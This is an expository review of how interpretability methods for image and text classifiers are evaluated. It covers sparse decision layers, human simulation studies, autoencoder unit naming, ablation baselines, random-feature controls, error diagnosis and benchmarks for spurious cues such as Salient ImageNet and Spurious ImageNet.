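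The study used 100 classes, with ten tasks per class for each kind of layer and five workers per task. The table gives the percentage of right answers, where guessing would score 33.3%.

| Tasks | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35.6 | 63.0 |
| Right photograph shows the hidden class | 44.0 | 72.2 |
| Right photograph shows another class | 30.6 | 57.3 |

The bottom row helps rule out a simple shortcut, in which workers guess the class from the pictures and then look for a photograph of it. The totals imply that the right photograph showed some other class in about six out of ten tasks, and workers still predicted the sparse layer's behavior well above chance on those tasks.

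The network was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Its sparse layer was 57.65% accurate and used about 39 features per class, so the five features workers saw were roughly an eighth of them. Five features are a far smaller part of the dense layer's evidence, so the workers' near-chance score on that layer mainly shows that five features can't represent a decision spread over hundreds. That is a good argument for sparsity, but it doesn't show that the dense layer's features are individually harder to understand. The two layers also had different photographs and right answers, so one set of tasks may have been harder than the other.

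The task was also easier than predicting a real decision, because workers only had to say which of three photographs scored highest for one class, not which of 1,000 classes the classifier would choose.

Simulation tests have to score people's answers against the classifier's predictions, not the true labels. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tested explanations of a bird classifier, counted an answer as a successful simulation if it matched the model's prediction, even a wrong one, and separately recorded whether the participant had picked the true species. Someone who knows birds could identify the true species without learning anything about the model. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models in place of people, which makes such tests cheap, but the earlier doubts about these substitutes apply here too.

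### Testing the names

The workers saw pictures of features, so the study didn't test written names. A good name should let someone who has never seen a feature predict its values. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea for sparse autoencoder units in image models.

Each image was cut into a grid of 4 by 4 patches, and a captioning model described every patch. A language model read the captions of five images that strongly activate a unit, together with the unit's value for each patch, and wrote a name for the unit. It then used the name and the captions of ten other images, five strongly activating and five random, to predict the unit's value for each patch. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

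Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and dataset, the autoencoders accounted for at least 89% of the variance in the activations, but the average name scores were only 0.02 to 0.43. The scores also didn't track the measure of image similarity that the CLIP study used to argue that autoencoder units are better than neurons. So neither good reconstruction nor a set of similar-looking images is much evidence that a unit's name fits.

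Some of the low scores may be due to the captions, which leave out much of what a patch shows. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions at random, the score fell to about zero, so the captions carried useful information. They also gave 16 people a version of the task for two units. For a unit that responds to branches, the people scored 0.51 on average and the language model 0.66. For a unit that responds to water, the scores were 0.63 and 0.88. Over 14 images, the people's scores and the model's had a correlation of 0.62, but the confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87, which is too wide to settle whether the model can replace people here.

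### Swapping words

A feature's name also implies how changing a word should affect the classifier's decision. If a feature supports "positive" and responds to words like "marvel", swapping "marvel" for a word that lowers the feature should push the decision towards "negative". Wong and colleagues tested this on the classifier of film-review sentences.

For each sentence, their program listed every feature whose word cloud showed a word in the sentence as evidence for the predicted label. It picked one of these features at random and replaced the word with a random one from that feature's opposite cloud. For example, changing "something likable about the marquis" to "something irritating about the marquis" lowered the score for "positive" from 0.73 to 0.34. Such swaps changed 73.1% of the sparse layer's decisions and 52.2% of the dense layer's.

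Part of this gap comes from how the program picks a feature. It picks at random, and in the dense layer even features with tiny weights qualify, so it will often pick one that hardly matters. Weighting the pick by each feature's contribution would have made the comparison fairer to the dense layer.

The test also can't separate the feature's effect from that of the rest of the classifier. Replacing "marvel" with "failure" would change the answer of almost any competent sentiment classifier, whether or not it had a feature like the one in the cloud. A useful control would substitute negative words from outside that feature's cloud. If they changed as many decisions, the word cloud would have added nothing. Wong and colleagues don't report such a comparison, so the 73.1% supports the word clouds in general more than it supports any single feature.

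### Identity words in a toxic-comment classifier

The toxic-comment case is more convincing because the word clouds suggested something nobody would have assumed. Wong and colleagues examined two BERT models that flag toxic comments. Toxic-BERT was already known to treat mentions of identity groups as signs of toxicity, and Debiased-BERT was an attempt to remove that bias.

They first fitted a sparse layer to each model and made word clouds for its features. In Toxic-BERT, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the clouds for features that indicate toxicity. This bias was hard to see in the dense layer, where such words made up only 7.5% of the clouds even for the ten features with the largest weights. Measuring the bias in the original model had required a set of comments with identity labels.

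In Debiased-BERT, identity words no longer appeared as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the clouds for features that indicate a harmless comment. This suggested that the training had reversed the bias instead of removing it. If so, adding an identity word to a toxic comment should make it look harmless to the classifier.

To check, the researchers took toxic sentences that the sparse version had labelled correctly and added the word "christianity" to the end of each. The sparse version then labelled 74.4% of them non-toxic. The original Debiased-BERT, with its dense layer, labelled 62.2% of the same altered sentences non-toxic. The explanation from the sparse layer had therefore predicted a fault in the original model.

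The two percentages aren't quite comparable. The researchers chose the sentences because the sparse version had caught them, and the original may have missed some of them even without the extra word. The original was about 92% accurate on a balanced test set, so those misses probably account for only a small part of the 62.2%.

The experiment's lack of a control matters more. Any harmless word might dilute a toxic sentence a little, and the three examples that Wong and colleagues print scored only 0.51 or 0.52 before the change, just above the 0.5 threshold. In one of them, the added word lowered the score from 0.52 to 0.49. If most of the sentences were that close to the threshold, a small drop would have been enough to change their classification. Adding a neutral word such as "furniture" to the same sentences would show how much of the effect comes from identity words. The bias is still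 the most likely explanation, since the word clouds had already suggested it, but the experiment doesn't measure its size well.

### Ablation

Ablation tests a single feature by replacing its value while keeping the input fixed, since changing the input affects many features at once. The difficulty is choosing the replacement value.

Zero is the usual replacement value, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the network. In the earlier ranking example, feature B was always close to 3.0. Setting it to zero lowers the hummingbird logit by about 1.5, although the feature never makes a difference of more than 0.2 between two photographs. Its average is a much better replacement. For the feeder feature, zero is better, because zero is its normal value and its average of 0.3 never occurs.

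Real networks contain both kinds of feature. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, setting features to zero reduced accuracy significantly less than setting them to their averages. Many of those features were probably zero most of the time, like the feeder.

Another option is resample ablation, which replaces the feature's value with its value on another, randomly chosen input, so the replacement is always a value that really occurs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead uses the constant that reduces the network's performance least. The easiest precaution is to repeat the test with another replacement value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* did, and to distrust any effect that disappears.

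Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests altogether. They object that removing one concept may disturb others, and that the altered activations may be unlike any a real image produces, so the network's response to them may mean little. The second objection is weaker for changes made in the decision layer, where the response is only a weighted sum, than for changes made earlier in the network or in the image itself.

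### Blurring the picture or switching off the unit

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) shows how far the two kinds of test can disagree. Sharma used a network that sorts photographs into 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The network's last stage represents each image as a 7 by 7 grid of patches, and Sharma trained an autoencoder with 8,192 units on those patches. Sharma then picked eight units with recognisable meanings, such as landing gear or cabin windows, and tested each on the 50 patches that activated it most.

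In one test, Sharma blurred the 3 by 3 block of patches around the spot where the unit was most active. In another, Sharma left the image unchanged and set the unit to zero across the whole grid. Each test had a random control.

| Change | Average drop in the correct class's logit | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the block around the unit's strongest patch | 4.50 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random block | 1.07 | 4.5% |
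| Set the unit to zero | 0.10 | 0% |
| Set a random unit to zero | 0.00 | 0% |

Blurring can overstate how much a unit matters, because a blurred block loses everything it showed, including whatever other units respond to. The clearest case is a unit that mostly responds to flap track fairings, the pods under an airliner's wing. Blurring around where it responds changed 54% of decisions and lowered the logit by 5.85, the largest effects among the eight units. Setting the unit to zero lowered the logit by only 0.012, the smallest effect among the eight. The classifier therefore barely depends on this unit, even though the unit is good at locating the evidence.

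Zeroing one unit can also understate the importance of the concept it represents. If several units respond to fairings, the classifier can still use the others when one is zeroed. Blicharz and Grunwald's text detectors had similar redundancy. If ablating one unit changes nothing, the classifier can therefore do without that unit, but it may still use the concept. Sharma suggests ablating related units together.

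The effect of an ablation also depends on where it is applied. When Sharma set the unit to zero only at its strongest patch, the logit fell by just 0.007. The network averages 49 patches before it computes the logit, so changing one of them is bound to have little effect.

The autoencoder's reconstruction error could also change a decision by itself, so Sharma measured the effect of zeroing units against a run in which the autoencoder reconstructed the activations with no units zeroed.

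The random controls could have been stricter. Many of the 8,192 units are likely to be inactive in any given photograph, and setting an inactive unit to zero does nothing. A unit that is about as active in the same photograph would be a fairer comparison. Likewise, a random block may land on sky. A block elsewhere on the aircraft would test whether these parts matter more than others.

### What random features can achieve

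Random controls are just as useful for judging accuracy. It is tempting to think that a classifier which decides through named features, and decides well, must have features that fit their names. *VLG-CBM* proves otherwise. Suppose a network has $d$ learned features $z$, and someone replaces them with $k$ "concepts" that are random mixtures of them, $W_c z$. A new linear layer on top of these mixtures can imitate any linear classifier $w^\top z + b$ with an expected squared error of at most

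$$\lambda_{\max}\Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big)\,\|w\|_2^2 \quad \text{if } k < d,$$

and zero if $k \ge d$. Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction.

This is because the new layer can undo the mixing. Suppose the classifier needs $3f_1 + f_2$, and the two mixtures are $c_1 = f_1 + f_2$ and $c_2 = f_1 - f_2$. Then $2c_1 + c_2$ gives the same score. The classifier would therefore be just as accurate if someone gave the mixtures meaningless names, such as "beak" and "feathers".

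Limiting the number of concepts per class makes it harder for the new layer to undo the mixing, because it can combine fewer mixtures. *VLG-CBM* measured accuracy with an average of five concepts per class.

| Concepts | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random mixtures | 68.9 | 41.5 |
| *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* | 53.5 | 60.3 |
| *VLG-CBM* | 75.8 | 73.2 |

On ImageNet, random mixtures do much worse than named concepts. On the bird photographs, they beat one of the two named methods by 15 points, even with only five per class. A sparse layer alone therefore does not show that the names mean anything, and the accuracy of random mixtures is a better baseline than guessing.

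Checking the concepts directly can expose the same fault. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tested several concept models on photographs of celebrities. The models always scored above 95% for the final labels on a measure that combines precision and recall, but their AUC for the concepts was never above 50%.

Korznikov and colleagues used random controls to test the other scores that researchers cite in defense of sparse autoencoders. They trained ordinary autoencoders on a language model's activations, and also trained versions in which some part stayed at or near its random starting values. In the best-scoring of these versions, each unit's direction could move only slightly from its random start. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, such a direction has practically no chance of matching any particular feature of the network.

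| Score | Fully trained | Best restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Descriptions that predict when a unit is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one unit | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In an autoencoder with 73,728 units, some will match a concept such as positive sentiment by chance. An analyst who searches a large autoencoder for a "feeder" unit will probably find one, so they should also run the search on an autoencoder with random parts for comparison.

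The restricted versions aren't entirely random. In the best one, the part that determines when a unit is active could still learn, so its units may respond to real patterns in the text even though their directions are nearly arbitrary. Full training also had a statistically significant advantage in about two thirds of the comparisons on the last two scores. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of autoencoders.

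One measure of faithfulness is how often an explanation leads to the same top class as the classifier. Kumar and Ahuja tested this measure on an explanation that was correct by construction, the decision layer's own weights. They split each class's weights into a direction and an overall size, then replaced the sizes with random numbers. The explanation still gave the classifier's top class for 97.5% of images.

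They recommend comparing the probabilities of all the classes instead:

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{x}\sum_{k}\big|p_k(x) - \hat p_k(x)\big|$$

where $p_k$ is the classifier's probability for class $k$, $\hat p_k$ is the probability that follows from the explanation, and $N$ is the number of images. The result is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. For the bee photograph, the classifier gave "hummingbird" about 66%. An explanation that implied 95% would name the same winner but have a distance of 0.29. With random sizes, the distance was 0.862, so this measure exposed the fault that the top class had hidden.

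Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven ways of finding concepts in a ResNet-50, with five concepts per class. One method matched the top class for 99.7% of images but had a distance of 0.384. A sparse autoencoder had the smallest distance, 0.195, but they judged none of the seven faithful. That standard is stricter than some explanations need. To explain why "hummingbird" scored higher than "bee", an analyst needs the difference between those two logits, but not accurate probabilities for every other class.

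### Is the sparse layer a different classifier?

One objection to the sparse layer is that it explains a new classifier instead of the original. Wong and colleagues fit the layer to the correct labels rather than to the original classifier's decisions, which does not ensure that the two classifiers agree.

Similar accuracy doesn't show that the sparse layer makes the same predictions as the dense one. On ImageNet, the dense layer is 74.0% accurate and the sparse layer 72.2%. Based on those figures alone, the two could agree on anywhere from 46.2% to 98.2% of the test images. The true share is probably towards the top of that range because both layers use the same features, but an analyst has to measure it.

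One reply is that the sparse layer changes only the weights, so each feature responds to the same inputs in both classifiers. A feature's name therefore applies to both, even if its contribution differs. This answers part of the objection, but the toxic-comment explanation also depended on the weights, since it concerned which words count against toxicity.

Another response is to use the sparse version itself to make the decisions, so that the explanation describes the classifier in use. Kumar and Ahuja agree that merging the explanation with the model removes the need to check faithfulness separately. Switching to the sparse version often lowers accuracy, which fell from 91.6% to 87.6% for Debiased-BERT.

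If the original dense layer has to stay, the analyst can use the sparse layer to form hypotheses and test each one on the original. Wong and colleagues did this with "christianity", and the hypothesis held. But when they edited photographs to add a chain-link fence or water, the sparse layer consistently switched to "ballplayer" or "snorkel", while the dense layer did so only in some cases.

The analyst could also fit the sparse layer to the original's predictions instead of the labels. This should raise the agreement, but it could make the layer less accurate. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted simple stand-in models to networks that predict numbers. Some matched the network closely but missed what made it better than simpler models, and in several cases they predicted the data worse than a linear model fitted directly to it. An analyst who uses this method should report both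 the sparse layer's accuracy and its agreement with the original.

The sparse layer can agree with the original classifier on most images and still disagree on many of the original's errors, which are the cases that matter most. Suppose the original gets 760 of 1,000 photographs right and 240 wrong, and the sparse layer gives the same answer on 740 of the correct ones and 100 of the errors. The two agree on 84% of all the photographs but on only 42% of the original's errors. For the other 140 errors, the sparse layer gives a different answer, so its contributions can't explain the original's mistake. The analyst would have to examine the dense layer's own contributions for those photographs.

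## Locating errors and reliance on irrelevant cues

The bee photograph shows how to trace a single mistake. With the feeder feature set to zero, the classifier answers "bee" instead of "hummingbird", so the analyst can blame the feeder. Wong and colleagues made this a general procedure. If the classifier assigns a photograph to class $p$ when the true label is $l$, each feature gets a blame score:

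$$\gamma_j(x) = w_{pj}\, f_j(x) - w_{lj}\, f_j(x)$$

This score measures how far the feature raises the wrong class above the right one. The feature with the highest score is the suspected cause of the error. Setting it to zero tests this by showing whether the classifier then chooses $l$.

| Feature | Blame score | Hummingbird's lead with the feature at zero | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.30 | 0.35 | Hummingbird |
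| Feathers | 0.10 | 0.55 | Hummingbird |
| Feeder | 2.20 | −1.55 | Bee |
| Stripes | −1.95 | 2.60 | Hummingbird |

With both biases at zero, the blame scores add up to hummingbird's lead of 0.65. Zeroing a feature corrects the answer only if its blame score exceeds the lead and no third class overtakes both.

### Blaming one feature for one mistake

Wong and colleagues found that zeroing a single feature corrected over 30% of their sparse layer's errors on ImageNet. For the adversarially trained network in their experiment with people, it corrected 26% of errors, or 5,673 photographs.

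These shares depend partly on how close the decisions were. If hummingbird had led by only 0.05, zeroing the beak or the feathers would also have corrected the answer, although the feeder would still have been the main problem. Even when zeroing one feature fixes an error, the error may have more than one cause. The analyst can check by counting how many other features would also fix it if zeroed.

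The zeroing also doesn't explain why the feature was active. Wong and colleagues therefore asked online workers whether the pattern behind the blamed feature was in the photograph, using 1,330 of the 5,673 errors and hiding the class names. Workers saw each photograph with two synthesised pictures. One showed the feature that most favoured the true class, and the other showed either the blamed feature or a random one. The workers marked every picture that matched the photograph and, if both did, chose the better match.

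| Feature shown | Matches the photograph | Better match than the true class's feature |
|---|---|---|
| Blamed feature | 70.7% | 60.1% |
| Random feature | 16.6% | 10.6% |

So in most cases the classifier had responded to something that people could see as well. But the random feature is a weak comparison, because most of the 2,048 features are probably almost inactive in any one photograph, while a blamed feature has to be active to cause the error. A stricter control would be a feature that is just as active but did not contribute to the mistake.

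The 60.1% also raises doubts about some of the labels. People who didn't know the classes usually thought the wrong class's pattern fitted the photograph better than the right class's. Some of these photographs may show both objects, and Neuhaus and colleagues point out that ImageNet has overlapping classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". An analyst should look at the photograph before calling the classifier's answer a mistake.

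The diagnosis is more useful for deciding what data to collect than for repairing the classifier directly. For an error that involved maracas and a feature for red tips, Wong and colleagues suggest adding training photographs of maracas without red tips. The blame score can't be used to correct errors while the classifier is in use, because it requires the true label, which nobody has at that point. The blamed feature also changes from one photograph to the next, and permanently switching off the feeder feature would cause a new error on the blurred hummingbird described earlier.

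The sparse layer also hints at which classes the classifier will mix up, since Wong and colleagues found that it confused two classes more often when they shared more features. Their adversarially trained network confused piers and suspension bridges 16% of the time in one direction and 24% in the other. The shared features are a good place to start looking for the reason, but they may not be the cause, because classes that look alike would both share features and be hard to tell apart.

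### What a group of mistakes has in common

Examining errors one at a time is slow and can't show whether they follow a pattern. Barlow, a method Singla and colleagues published in 2020, looks for features that many errors share. It fits a decision tree, at most three levels deep, to the 20 features that carry the most information about errors. Each branch contains the images whose feature values fall in a certain range.

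Two numbers describe a branch $C$ within a group of images $S$:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{errors in } C}{\text{images in } C}, \qquad \text{error coverage} = \frac{\text{errors in } C}{\text{errors in } S}$$

The error rate of the whole group is the base error rate. A useful branch must do well on both measures. A branch with three images, all misclassified, has an error rate of 100% but explains almost nothing about the group. Singla and colleagues look for branches with an error rate more than 10 percentage points above the base and a coverage above 20%. They rank branches by the product of the two numbers.

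Their main example is an ordinary ResNet-50 that misclassifies 30.9% of the photographs labelled "purse". The tree splits these photographs at a value of about 0.36 on feature 1456, which responds to buckles. The published figures for the low branch are enough to work out the rest of this table.

| Purse photographs | Share of photographs | Error rate | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckle feature low | 47% | 41.8% | 64% |
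| Buckle feature high | 53% | 21.0% | 36% |
| All | 100% | 30.9% | 100% |

The branch holds 64% of the errors, but it contains 47% of the purses and so would hold about 47% of the errors even if buckles made no difference. Singla and colleagues score a tree by averaging its branches' error rates, weighted by each branch's share of the errors. This score is the chance of finding another error by picking an error at random and then picking a random photograph from the same branch. For purses it is 34.3%, only 3.4 points above the base rate. The buckle helps predict errors but leaves most of the variation in them unexplained.

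Grouping images by predicted class reveals false alarms instead. When the same network predicts "Rhodesian ridgeback", a dog breed, it is wrong 20.9% of the time. The error rate rises to 31.8% when the feature for dog collars is low. That branch holds 30% of the photographs and 46% of the errors.

Branches like these are common. With a single split, 59.6% of ImageNet classes had a branch that met both thresholds when images were grouped by true label, and 21.1% did when images were grouped by prediction. With three levels, the shares rose to 90.0% and 64.9%, although a deeper tree also has more branches that could meet the thresholds by chance.

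Singla and colleagues describe their results as correlations. The tree shows that the ResNet-50 is more likely to misclassify purses without buckles, but not that it relies on buckles, because the buckle feature comes from a separate, adversarially trained network. Purses without buckles might also be softer, for example, and look more like other bags.

Editing the buckle out of some photographs would test this directly. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) states that such an edit should ideally alter only one concept and be noticeable to people. A barely visible change can also flip a decision, but it doesn't show which concepts the classifier uses.

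### Errors caused by something missing

Methods that explain one image at a time have trouble when an error is caused by a missing cue, such as a buckle, because a heatmap can't highlight something that isn't there. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) demonstrates this with a small image network fine-tuned on photographs in which a red patch was planted as a shortcut for recognising sheep. The network came to rely on the patch and labelled a sheep without one as a cow. A Grad-CAM heatmap of that photograph did not indicate why.

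The researchers instead looked for the training image that had most influenced the decision, and for the pixels in it that mattered. These pixels showed the red patch. Barlow avoids the problem differently, by comparing photographs in which a feature is high with photographs in which it is low.

### The study with engineers

Singla and colleagues tested Barlow in one-hour sessions with 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft. The participants imagined that their team was about to deploy a classifier, an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Each inspected two groups of images, first one of five groups with features that were easy to describe and then a random group. For every branch of a two-level tree, they could see the error rate, coverage, photographs and a visualisation of the feature.

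All 14 participants could describe the features in at least one group, and ten could do so in both. They also spotted suspicious cues. One noticed that the classifier used what looked like a hair detector to recognise seat belts. Another concluded that it did well on water jugs only if the photograph was professional or had a clean background. A third saw that it used the same feature for zebra patterns and spatulas.

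The most popular remedy was to collect more data. For tiger cats, one participant wanted to check whether most training photographs had a green background and, if so, add more varied ones. Participants were generally enthusiastic about the tool.

The study had no comparison group and no known right answers, and nobody carried out the proposed remedies. The study is good evidence that the trees give engineers specific ideas, but not that those ideas are correct or would reduce errors. The first group of images was also easier than a typical group.

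### When the label may be wrong

Kerrigan and colleagues built their error rankings for autoencoder units into a tool called SAEfarer. In 2026 they tested it with five PhD students who work on interpretability, in two-hour video calls. After a tutorial and practice, each student spent 30 minutes exploring the news classifier. The students found the rankings helpful and gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100, which counts as "good".

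Their main difficulty was that SAEfarer showed only a few words around each activation, sometimes too few to tell whether the classifier or the label was wrong. One unit, for instance, often activated on articles labeled Sci/Tech that the classifier had put under Business. An article about a software company's profits could reasonably go under either heading, so a reader would need the whole article to judge.

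The short excerpts are also why the students sometimes failed to reproduce a unit's behaviour. A unit's value on one word can depend on other words in the article, so an excerpt pasted into the test box may not activate it. Most of the students wanted to see every unit that was active on a given text, which would let them trace a single mistake to its possible causes, as the blame scores do for neurons.

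The pilot had five students and no planted errors, so it can't show how often people would correctly identify the cause of a mistake. But it shows that an error ranking should come with the full inputs, and that someone should check a sample of the labels before attributing errors to the model.

### Patterns that two classes share

Methods that start from errors miss any cue that causes no errors, so the analyst also has to inspect the features for each class when the predictions are right.

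Wong and colleagues tried this with an ordinary ResNet-50. For each kind of decision layer, they randomly picked 1,000 pairs of classes in which the same feature had a substantial weight for both classes. Workers saw the class names and the three photographs from each class that activated the feature most. They said whether the six photographs had a common pattern and described it. For each class, they also said whether the pattern belonged to the object or its surroundings.

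Using two classes helps isolate the pattern. Three photographs of ballplayers might all show caps, grass and a fence, but if three more come from the class "chain-link fence", only the fence is likely to appear in all six. Workers identified a common pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse layer than for the dense one, and judged a smaller share of the sparse layer's patterns to be spurious. They most often named patterns of colour or shape.

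Singla and Feizi object that the workers saw no heatmaps, so the workers could have named something the photographs had in common that did not activate the feature. The study also leaves out any feature that has a substantial weight for only one class, so the feeder feature would not have appeared if its weight had been substantial only for "hummingbird".

### Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi inspected one class at a time and added heatmaps. For each of a class's top five neurons, workers saw the photographs, heatmaps and feature attacks described earlier, next to a definition of the class and example photographs. They decided whether the highlighted part belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. If at least three of five workers chose a separate object or the background, Singla and Feizi classified the neuron as spurious for that class.

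This first study covered 232 classes, and workers judged 160 of 1,160 class-neuron pairs to be spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the study to all 1,000 classes. This brought the total to 630 spurious pairs out of 5,000 (12.6%), spread over 357 classes. In 15 classes, all five neurons were spurious.

One of these classes, "dog sled", is an example in *DEXTER* (2025), which uses generated images and text to explain features like these. In its user study, 100 online workers judged how well the generated images matched the parts of a photograph that the classifier relied on. They answered "none" less often for *DEXTER*'s images than for those of a competing method. The study did not test whether people can discover a cue.

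One neuron in the extended study probably responds to mountains. Workers judged it spurious for the Alpine ibex, the marmot and skis, but core for classes such as valleys and volcanoes. This is further evidence that a feature can be core for one class and spurious for another.

Singla and Feizi tested whether classifiers depend on these cues by adding noise to the regions the heatmaps marked. For the class "drake" (a male duck), noise in any spurious region lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40 points, while noise in any core region lowered it by less than 5. Across all classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise in spurious regions as from noise in core ones.

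Singla, Moayeri and Feizi used noise to compare 42 models. Transformers were more sensitive to spurious regions than convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNet-50), and adversarial training made ResNets more sensitive to these regions. Researchers usually search for cues in adversarially trained networks, so a cue they find may be weaker in an ordinary network.

Adding noise to a region of an image can show that a classifier uses that region, but not that the classifier should ignore it. For example, the flame in a photograph of a lit match can hide the matchstick, and people would also take the flame as a sign that a match is there. The test doesn't show whether the cue alone can make the classifier predict the class, either.

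### Why one count is 630 and the other 322

Neuhaus and colleagues searched only for harmful features. A machine learning researcher looked at ten components per class and marked one as harmful if it met three conditions.

1. The image synthesised from grey mainly showed something other than the class object.
2. The five training photographs with the highest values all showed the same thing.
3. The heatmaps were mostly off the class object.

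This took about 13 hours and produced 337 components. A second person checked them and rejected 15, leaving 322 in 233 classes. The second person saw only the components the first had marked, so they could remove false alarms but not find components the first had missed.

| | Salient ImageNet | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected per class | 5 neurons | 10 components |
| Looking for | Any spurious feature | Harmful spurious features |
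| Who decides | Majority of five online workers | Two people who must agree |
| Result | 630 of 5,000, in 357 classes | 322 of 10,000, in 233 classes |

The stricter definition probably explains most of the difference. A feature can respond to the background, and so count as spurious in Salient ImageNet, without being strong enough to produce the class from a grey image. The neuron count also includes near-duplicates, like those for "groom". The two groups used different networks, so neither total is an estimate of how many spurious features ImageNet classifiers have.

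The lists also overlap only partly. Neuhaus and colleagues chose 100 of their harmful features, each from a different class, for further tests. Salient ImageNet lists no spurious feature for 46 of those classes, including "hummingbird", "freight car" and "koala". A class with no entry on one list may still have a serious problem.

### Photographs of the cue alone

Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed their findings with real photographs that contain the cue but not the object. They used the nine million photographs they had already sorted by component value. For each feature they illustrate, they checked 625 of the highest-ranked photographs and kept those that fooled four classifiers. The number kept ranged from 77 for "hummingbird" to 179 for "freight car", where the cue is graffiti.

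An irrelevant cue can mislead a classifier in at least two ways. In a spurious class extension, the classifier applies the class to things outside it, such as a feeder with no bird. This error may never lower test accuracy. In the other case, two classes share a cue that is more common in one of them. Jets of water appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the classifier labels many fountains as fireboats, and these errors do show up in an ordinary test.

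For wider testing, they built a dataset, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of the 100 chosen features. Two people agreed that each photograph shows the cue without the object, and at least two of the four classifiers had to misclassify it. The spurious score for a class is an AUC. Each pair has one real photograph of the class and one of the cue alone, and the score is the share of pairs in which the classifier gives the class a higher probability for the real one. A classifier that ignored the cue should score 1. The table shows averages over the 100 classes.

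| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Spurious score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| BEiT-L, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 88.6% | 0.921 |
| EVA-Giant, first trained on other large datasets | 89.8% | 0.919 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, including some of the cues, such as bird feeders and flags. A network that trains on it first is therefore trained to tell these cues apart from hummingbirds and flagpoles. This probably explains much of ConvNeXt-L's improvement from 0.803 to 0.910. Neuhaus and colleagues found no strong advantage for transformers or convolutional networks. This differs from the noise experiments, but the two tests measure different things.

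In the adversarially trained network, the score for "flagpole" was 0.279. A score below 0.5 means that a flag without a pole usually looked more like a flagpole to the classifier than a real flagpole did.

High scores can also be misleading, because the AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. If every hummingbird got a probability of 0.99 and every empty feeder got 0.90, the score would be a perfect 1, yet the classifier would label every feeder a hummingbird. Something like this happens with the class "quill", for which the cue is handwriting. ConvNeXt-L scores 0.93 after training on ImageNet-21k, but it labels more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting as quills. A report should give this percentage next to the AUC.

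The photographs are also a biased sample, because they come from the top of the ranking and four classifiers helped to select them. The scores therefore don't show how often a flag or a feeder would cause an error in everyday use. The bias may make those four classifiers look worse than other models.

A small check without any such selection suggests that the problem is real. Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten photographs each of bird feeders, canal-side buildings and American flags, without using predictions or component values. The adversarially trained network labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the buildings "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". The check covered only thirty photographs and one network, but 21 errors are far too many to be an effect of the filtering. SpuFix, their proposed correction, reduced the errors to seven.

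### Can people find a cue that nobody suspects?

Neuhaus and colleagues found hundreds of cues, but nobody knows how many they missed, because there is no complete list for ImageNet. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, avoided this problem by planting the cues themselves. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag, adding a pattern of stripes or blurring the background.

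They then added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as flawed if this changed its answer to the altered class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time. This gave them networks with known faults on which to test explanations.

In the main experiment, 200 people rated whether they would recommend using a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious cues. Participants saw heatmaps, TCAV scores for named concepts, the most influential training images, or only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

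| Explanation | No warning: sound | No warning: flawed | Warning: sound | Warning: flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the TCAV group rejected the flawed classifier, and only when warned. Without a warning, heatmaps and TCAV still lowered its rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a team that felt neutral about a flawed medical classifier might well deploy it.

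Heatmaps also raised false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues put the tag on images for a network that didn't rely on it, the heatmaps still highlighted the tag. TCAV had fewer false alarms, and it detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically. It missed the blurred background even when they tested for it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, concluding that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation on this task. The figures in Adebayo and colleagues' paper are partly consistent with this view. On images without the tag, three of the four heatmap methods produced only weakly similar maps for sound and flawed networks, so the maps contained some trace of the fault. However, a developer who has only the flawed network has no maps from a sound one for comparison.

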